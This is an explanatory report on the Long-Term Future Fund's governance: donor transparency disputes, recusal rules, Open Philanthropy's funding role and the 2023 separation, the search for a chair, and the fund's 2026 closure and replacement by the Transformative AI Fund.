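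Other donors worried that their money would vanish into a "black hole". Parikh answered in April 2022 that EA Funds passed private grants to private funders, so that donors weren't paying for projects they couldn't see. The 2023 figures don't fit that assurance, because Bergal and colleagues count the 52 among the fund's own grantees and report referring only two grants elsewhere. EA Funds had originally announced only that it might forward an application if it was uncomfortable paying for it privately.

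Parikh also thought that EA Funds mostly suited donors who were happy to rely on its managers' judgement. Robert Jones pointed out that Giving What We Can was recommending such funds to "most people", who had no way of assessing the managers. Zhang agreed that there seemed to be a "communication mismatch".

The argument grew harsher in the longer version of the thread, *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*. One commenter called the fund a black box that could be paying its managers' friends, and another compared a request for trust to a confidence trick. Zhang was hurt and replied that the fund already published far more than most institutions. Zhang also argued that detecting fraud requires auditors with access to the accounts, and suggested that anyone uncomfortable with trusting the managers should give elsewhere.

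Donors also used the reports to decide whether they agreed with the managers' choices, though Zhang was right that a longer public list would not prove that the money was safe. An auditor can confirm that $250,000 reached a conference without judging whether the conference was a good idea.

One commenter suggested letting donors restrict their gifts to publicly reported projects. Parikh doubted that this would change anything, because the fund could pay for the unreported grants with other donors' money. The figures support Parikh's doubt, since unreported grants received 11% of the money and restricted gifts would have had to exceed 89% of the fund's spending to force it to cut any of those grants. Parikh was still willing to ask for the option if more donors wanted it.

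## Working for Open Philanthropy while chairing the fund, and the handover

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund worked in the same small field as their applicants, so they often had to judge applications from friends, housemates and colleagues. In February 2020, a year before Bergal became chair, Habryka proposed rules for these cases in *Request for Feedback* (2020). The Centre for Effective Altruism was already drafting a general policy that would bar managers from proposing grants to organisations they worked for or helped to govern. Habryka wanted to cover personal ties as well.

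### Recusal and disclosure

Under Habryka's draft, managers would recuse themselves if the applicant was a close relative, a current partner, or someone they had been in a relationship with during the past year. In most other cases they could still vote if they disclosed the tie, including when they were the applicant's housemate or close friend, had worked with the applicant on a substantial project, or were evaluating the applicant for an unrelated job or grant. Bergal would later be in this last position whenever she also assessed one of the fund's applicants for Open Philanthropy.

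Habryka wanted to keep recusal rare because usually only one or two managers understood a project well enough to judge it, and they were also the most likely to know the people involved. The managers could spend only about an hour together on each grant, so if the one who understood a project withdrew, the others would have to take that person's word for it or reject the project.

Several readers found this too lenient. One thought that a close friendship or an active collaboration should obviously require recusal. A commenter called Larks objected that the recusal was "quite weak" if colleagues took the expert's word. By contrast, a US Supreme Court judge who steps aside takes no part in the debate or vote. Larks argued that the policy would achieve nothing if conflicted managers still made the decision in practice, and that other managers should research the application themselves.

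Vollmer also favoured recusal, but thought the conflicted manager could still supply information. Colleagues would then have to investigate more closely, which Habryka wanted anyway. Habryka replied that people who recuse themselves tend to stop making the case for a grant, so the fund would miss some of its best opportunities.

The later rules were closer to Vollmer's view. EA Funds shared a provisional version in the comments on the 2021 appointments. By default, managers with a close friendship or working relationship with an applicant would not discuss or vote on the grant. They would give up access to the evaluation document so that colleagues could write freely. They could still offer an opinion, as an outside referee would. A chair with a conflict would have to tell the executive director of EA Funds and find someone else to oversee the grant. If nobody else could judge a project and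 no other good funder could take it, the fund might let the conflicted manager evaluate it.

EA Funds did not require managers to publish their conflicts or recusals. Habryka had proposed little recusal and a lot of disclosure, but the new rules did the opposite. They gave managers and applicants more privacy, but donors could no longer tell how often conflicts arose. Larks had argued in 2020 that the fund's donors depended on public disclosure, much as investors in a listed company do.

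The fund still published some recusals. In the spring 2021 round, Bergal evaluated a $5,280 grant for Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk. According to the fund's May 2021 report, Gleave and Habryka took no part in the vote or final discussion. They were the only other permanent managers, so Bergal made the decision with three guest managers who were in their first round. Eth and Gooen also recused themselves from the decision on a $70,000 grant to the research group Rethink Priorities.

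Neither note explains the connection. Both cover only the vote and the final discussion, so readers can't tell whether the recused managers had influenced the evaluation earlier. Filan's case involved little money, but it shows how quickly recusals could shrink a committee of six.

### Open Philanthropy's part in the fund

Bergal couldn't address her tie to Open Philanthropy by recusing herself, because Open Philanthropy was a donor to the fund, not an applicant, and its money helped pay for almost every grant she approved.

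Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. When Parikh announced Bergal's departure, he disclosed that it had also covered the whole operating budget of EA Funds in the year to August 2023. He put operating costs for all four funds, including his own salary, at roughly $700,000 a year, a small amount compared with the more than $35 million that EA Funds distributed in 2022. Losing this money would have threatened EA Funds itself, rather than only reducing the number of grants it could make.

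Claire Zabel, who supervised Bergal at Open Philanthropy, led its team for building the longtermist community. She sat on the board of Effective Ventures UK, the charity EA Funds belonged to, and regularly advised Parikh on strategy and day-to-day questions. From November 2022, she also supervised Max Daniel, who chaired the EA Infrastructure Fund. Parikh was therefore taking advice from a board member who worked for a major donor and managed the chairs of two of the four funds.

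Zabel had also helped allocate some of the Long-Term Future Fund's money. In late 2020 the fund set aside up to $200,000 for projects from a fellowship for longtermist entrepreneurs. A committee of Zabel, Vollmer and staff from two other grantmakers chose the projects, and Vollmer kept a veto over the fund's share. By the May 2021 report, only one grant had gone ahead, worth up to $106,000 and split equally between the fund and Open Philanthropy. The report discloses this arrangement, and Bergal wrote that she trusted the committee's collective judgement.

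Before Bergal, Nick Beckstead had also run the fund while working at Open Philanthropy, managing it alone until July 2018. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Funds* (2018), Beckstead explained that he had meant to use the fund for grants he couldn't make through his employer. He found fewer of these than he expected, partly because Open Philanthropy's budget was growing, and thought the fund should be run by people who couldn't make most of their grants elsewhere. The Centre for Effective Altruism had also come to worry that drawing managers only from Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell would narrow the range of views behind funding decisions.

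Beckstead's first reason applied less to Bergal. Her open form brought in many people who hadn't applied to Open Philanthropy, so the fund gave her access to projects that her other job did not. The Centre for Effective Altruism's worry about the range of views also applied to her, although she shared decisions with a committee.

### Arguments over the overlap

Parikh defended the arrangement on several grounds. Most of the fund's money had come from other donors. Open Philanthropy attached few restrictions to its grants and, as an organisation, saw little of what EA Funds did, although Bergal and Daniel saw a great deal. Staff who worked at both did their fund work as volunteers.

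Bergal also published a disclaimer with her grant evaluations in the May 2021 report and the 2023 report by Bergal and colleagues. She wrote that the views were her own, and that the fund's decision to make or refuse a grant didn't make Open Philanthropy any more or less likely to do the same. This helped applicants, who might otherwise have read too much into her decision. The disclaimer didn't address whether Open Philanthropy's opinions affected the fund's decisions.

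In her departure post, Bergal wrote that the fund had helped her at Open Philanthropy. Reading open applications taught her what people wanted to work on, and the experience led her to push her team there to make grants faster, simplify its procedures and look into some areas sooner. These benefits came from the same close contact that made the fund less independent.

The most specific evidence of Open Philanthropy's influence came from inside the fund, in two accounts of managers deferring to it without anyone there asking them to. Parikh had spoken to several fund managers who thought the fund should give more weight to Open Philanthropy's views. Neither Parikh nor the Open Philanthropy grantmaker responsible for evaluating EA Funds thought this necessary. Kagan recalled that managers who were short of time tended to rely on Open Philanthropy's evaluation of a person or organisation.

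This kind of deference matters most to applicants whom Open Philanthropy has already turned down. If the fund relies on the same judgement, they don't get the independent second review they expected. Parikh hoped that more separation would make small and medium-sized projects less dependent on a single funder and make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. He didn't give examples of anyone who had kept quiet about a disagreement.

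Neither the fund's managers nor its public critics identified a grant that the fund had made improperly because of Open Philanthropy. One longtime donor, commenting on Parikh's announcement, called the fund a "slush fund" for Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures to give to their friends, but added that this impression might be outdated or unfair to the Long-Term Future Fund. Zhang asked for examples of bad grants or wrongly rejected applications, but the donor didn't want to dispute particular grants in public.

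The lack of an example is only modest evidence that nothing went wrong. About one in six of the fund's grantees in 2022 and early 2023 opted out of public reports, and outsiders could not see whether the fund had rejected any applicants out of deference.

### The separation of August 2023

Parikh announced the separation on 2 August 2023. Daniel stepped down that day, and Bergal planned to leave in October. Open Philanthropy's staff had proposed the separation earlier that year, after the FTX Future Fund ended and left the field with fewer large funders. Parikh thought EA Funds was unlikely to let anyone chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy again, though this wasn't a firm commitment. Eth pointed out that ordinary fund managers could still work at Open Philanthropy. Parikh would also meet with another board member instead of Zabel.

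Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with a temporary match. For six months it would add $2 to every $1 the public gave to the Long-Term Future Fund or the EA Infrastructure Fund, up to $3.5 million per fund. Zabel wanted the match to give more weight to the judgement of donors outside Open Philanthropy, and warned against reading it as a strong endorsement. The match excluded the largest donors in the field because Zabel didn't want the funds to come to depend on them instead.

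Parikh expected the Long-Term Future Fund to receive $360,000 a month, with $120,000 from the public and $240,000 from the match. Parikh calculated that the fund would need another $213,000 a month in donations to reach the $1 million it wanted to spend, since each dollar would bring in two more in matching funds.

That calculation leaves out the $3.5 million limit. The table shows the effect over six months.

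| Scenario | Public donations | Match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected donations | $0.72M | $1.44M | $2.16M |
| Parikh's target, ignoring the limit | $1.99M | $3.98M | $5.97M |
| Donations needed with the limit | $2.50M | $3.50M | $6.00M |

The public would have had to give about $500,000 more than Parikh's target. Zhang and Parikh seem to have allowed for this in their late-August appeal, which asked for about $2.7 million for the fund. The full match would have brought that to $6.2 million.

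By 21 December 2023, donors had used up the fund's entire match, which required at least $1.75 million in eligible gifts. That was more than double the $720,000 Parikh had expected over the full six months. The EA Infrastructure Fund had drawn $1.3 million of its $3.5 million.

While the match lasted, Open Philanthropy supplied two-thirds of the matched money, a larger share than its 45% of the fund's total in 2022. The match reduced Open Philanthropy's control more than its contribution, because the fund had to persuade other people to donate before Open Philanthropy would pay. Spending stayed well below $1 million a month. The next payout report, by Zhang and colleagues, lists $5.36 million paid out in the eleven months to March 2024, or about $490,000 a month.

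### The search for a new chair

*The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair* (Zhang, Parikh and Bergal, 2023) advertised Bergal's job on 5 October 2023, less than four weeks before she was due to leave. The fund offered $120,000 to $240,000 a year for work that Bergal had done as a volunteer, and strongly preferred someone full-time. The new chair would set strategy, raise money, manage the other managers and evaluate grants. About 30 candidates would do interviews and paid trial tasks, and the person chosen would start with a three-month trial. Applications were open until 23 October, so the fund had little chance of appointing anyone before Bergal's planned departure.

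The advertisement acknowledged that the managers still disagreed on many questions. They hadn't settled whether the fund should stay longtermist or focus on catastrophes that might happen sooner, or how much it should favour AI risk over other dangers such as engineered pandemics. They were also unsure whether to oppose the big AI companies more directly, whether independent researchers were a better use of money than established organisations, and how much forecasting mattered.

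Bergal had written a strategy when she applied to be chair in 2021, yet such basic questions were still open when she left. In practice, the managers had answered some of them through their grants, most of which went to AI work and many to independent researchers. A full-time chair could have turned those habits into a policy or changed them.

Commenters on the advertisement also questioned the fund's independence. One worried that the strong preference for a chair in the San Francisco Bay Area would keep funding concentrated there, at a time when the fund was separating from Open Philanthropy. Parikh answered that the other full-time staff worked in Berkeley and many people in the field lived nearby. Larks noted that the Effective Ventures board could still dismiss the fund's staff. Zhang accepted that this gave the board some real oversight, but found it frustrating to have the drawbacks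 of belonging to a large organisation with few of the benefits.

The managers extended the deadline to 17 November and had assessed a first batch of candidates by 21 November. The payout report covering the period to March 2024 lists Parikh as chair in one place and as interim chair in another. Bergal is no longer among its authors. By then the fund had stopped considering new applications for the job, and EA Funds was leaving Effective Ventures.

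In December 2025, Ryan Carey asked under the advertisement what had happened to the search, and guessed from the website that the fund had decided against hiring a chair. Carey also wondered whether the fund had really made only $750,000 in grants that year. Zhang and colleagues' post shows no reply to either question. When the fund closed, EA Funds still called Parikh its former lead, which suggests that the search never produced a permanent chair.

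### The fund's closure and replacement

On 11 August 2026, EA Funds announced the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund and the launch of the Transformative AI Fund, according to *Transformative AI Fund* (2026), an index page on the EA Forum. Parikh, who wrote the closure announcement, gave several reasons for closing the fund but noted that other managers might not share all of them.

One reason was that AI safety had more funders. Few others made grants in the field when the fund began in 2017, but by 2026 several ran large programmes for research, policy and people changing careers. The managers also had other work they thought would do more good. Habryka, for instance, had recently started Lightcone Commons, a platform through which several funders choose projects together.

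Although the fund had distanced itself from its largest donor, Parikh also described friction with the Centre for Effective Altruism, which by then housed EA Funds. Some of the grants that most excited him, such as those to companies or for work close to political advocacy, were legally complicated or risky for the Centre's reputation. Over time, he had begun to limit what the fund would consider in order to suit the Centre. He thought this was a reasonable tradeoff for the Centre to make, but he didn't want to make it himself.

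About $3.7 million remained. The managers kept control of three-quarters of it, about $2.8 million, for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, and planned to distribute much of this through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million went to the Transformative AI Fund.

Routing money through Habryka's platform created a new conflict of interest. Lightcone waived its 5% fee on the fund's contribution, worth at most about $140,000. A commenter welcomed the waiver but was more concerned that, in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter considered this inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it. In 2020, Habryka had made a similar argument for disclosure.

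The new fund settled two of the questions left open in 2023. It focuses on risks from powerful AI, and supports work on biological and nuclear risks only where they overlap with AI. It also has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, and EA Funds is hiring a full-time programme officer to work with Lundin. Parikh agreed that full-time staff are better at processing many small grants. But he thought people who spend most of their time on research or running organisations are more likely to notice important projects that others have overlooked, and the Long-Term Future Fund had relied on such people.

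Parikh stayed on as an adviser. Lundin's team kept applications open year-round and plans to publish quarterly reports with figures on its reply times, the first before the end of 2026.
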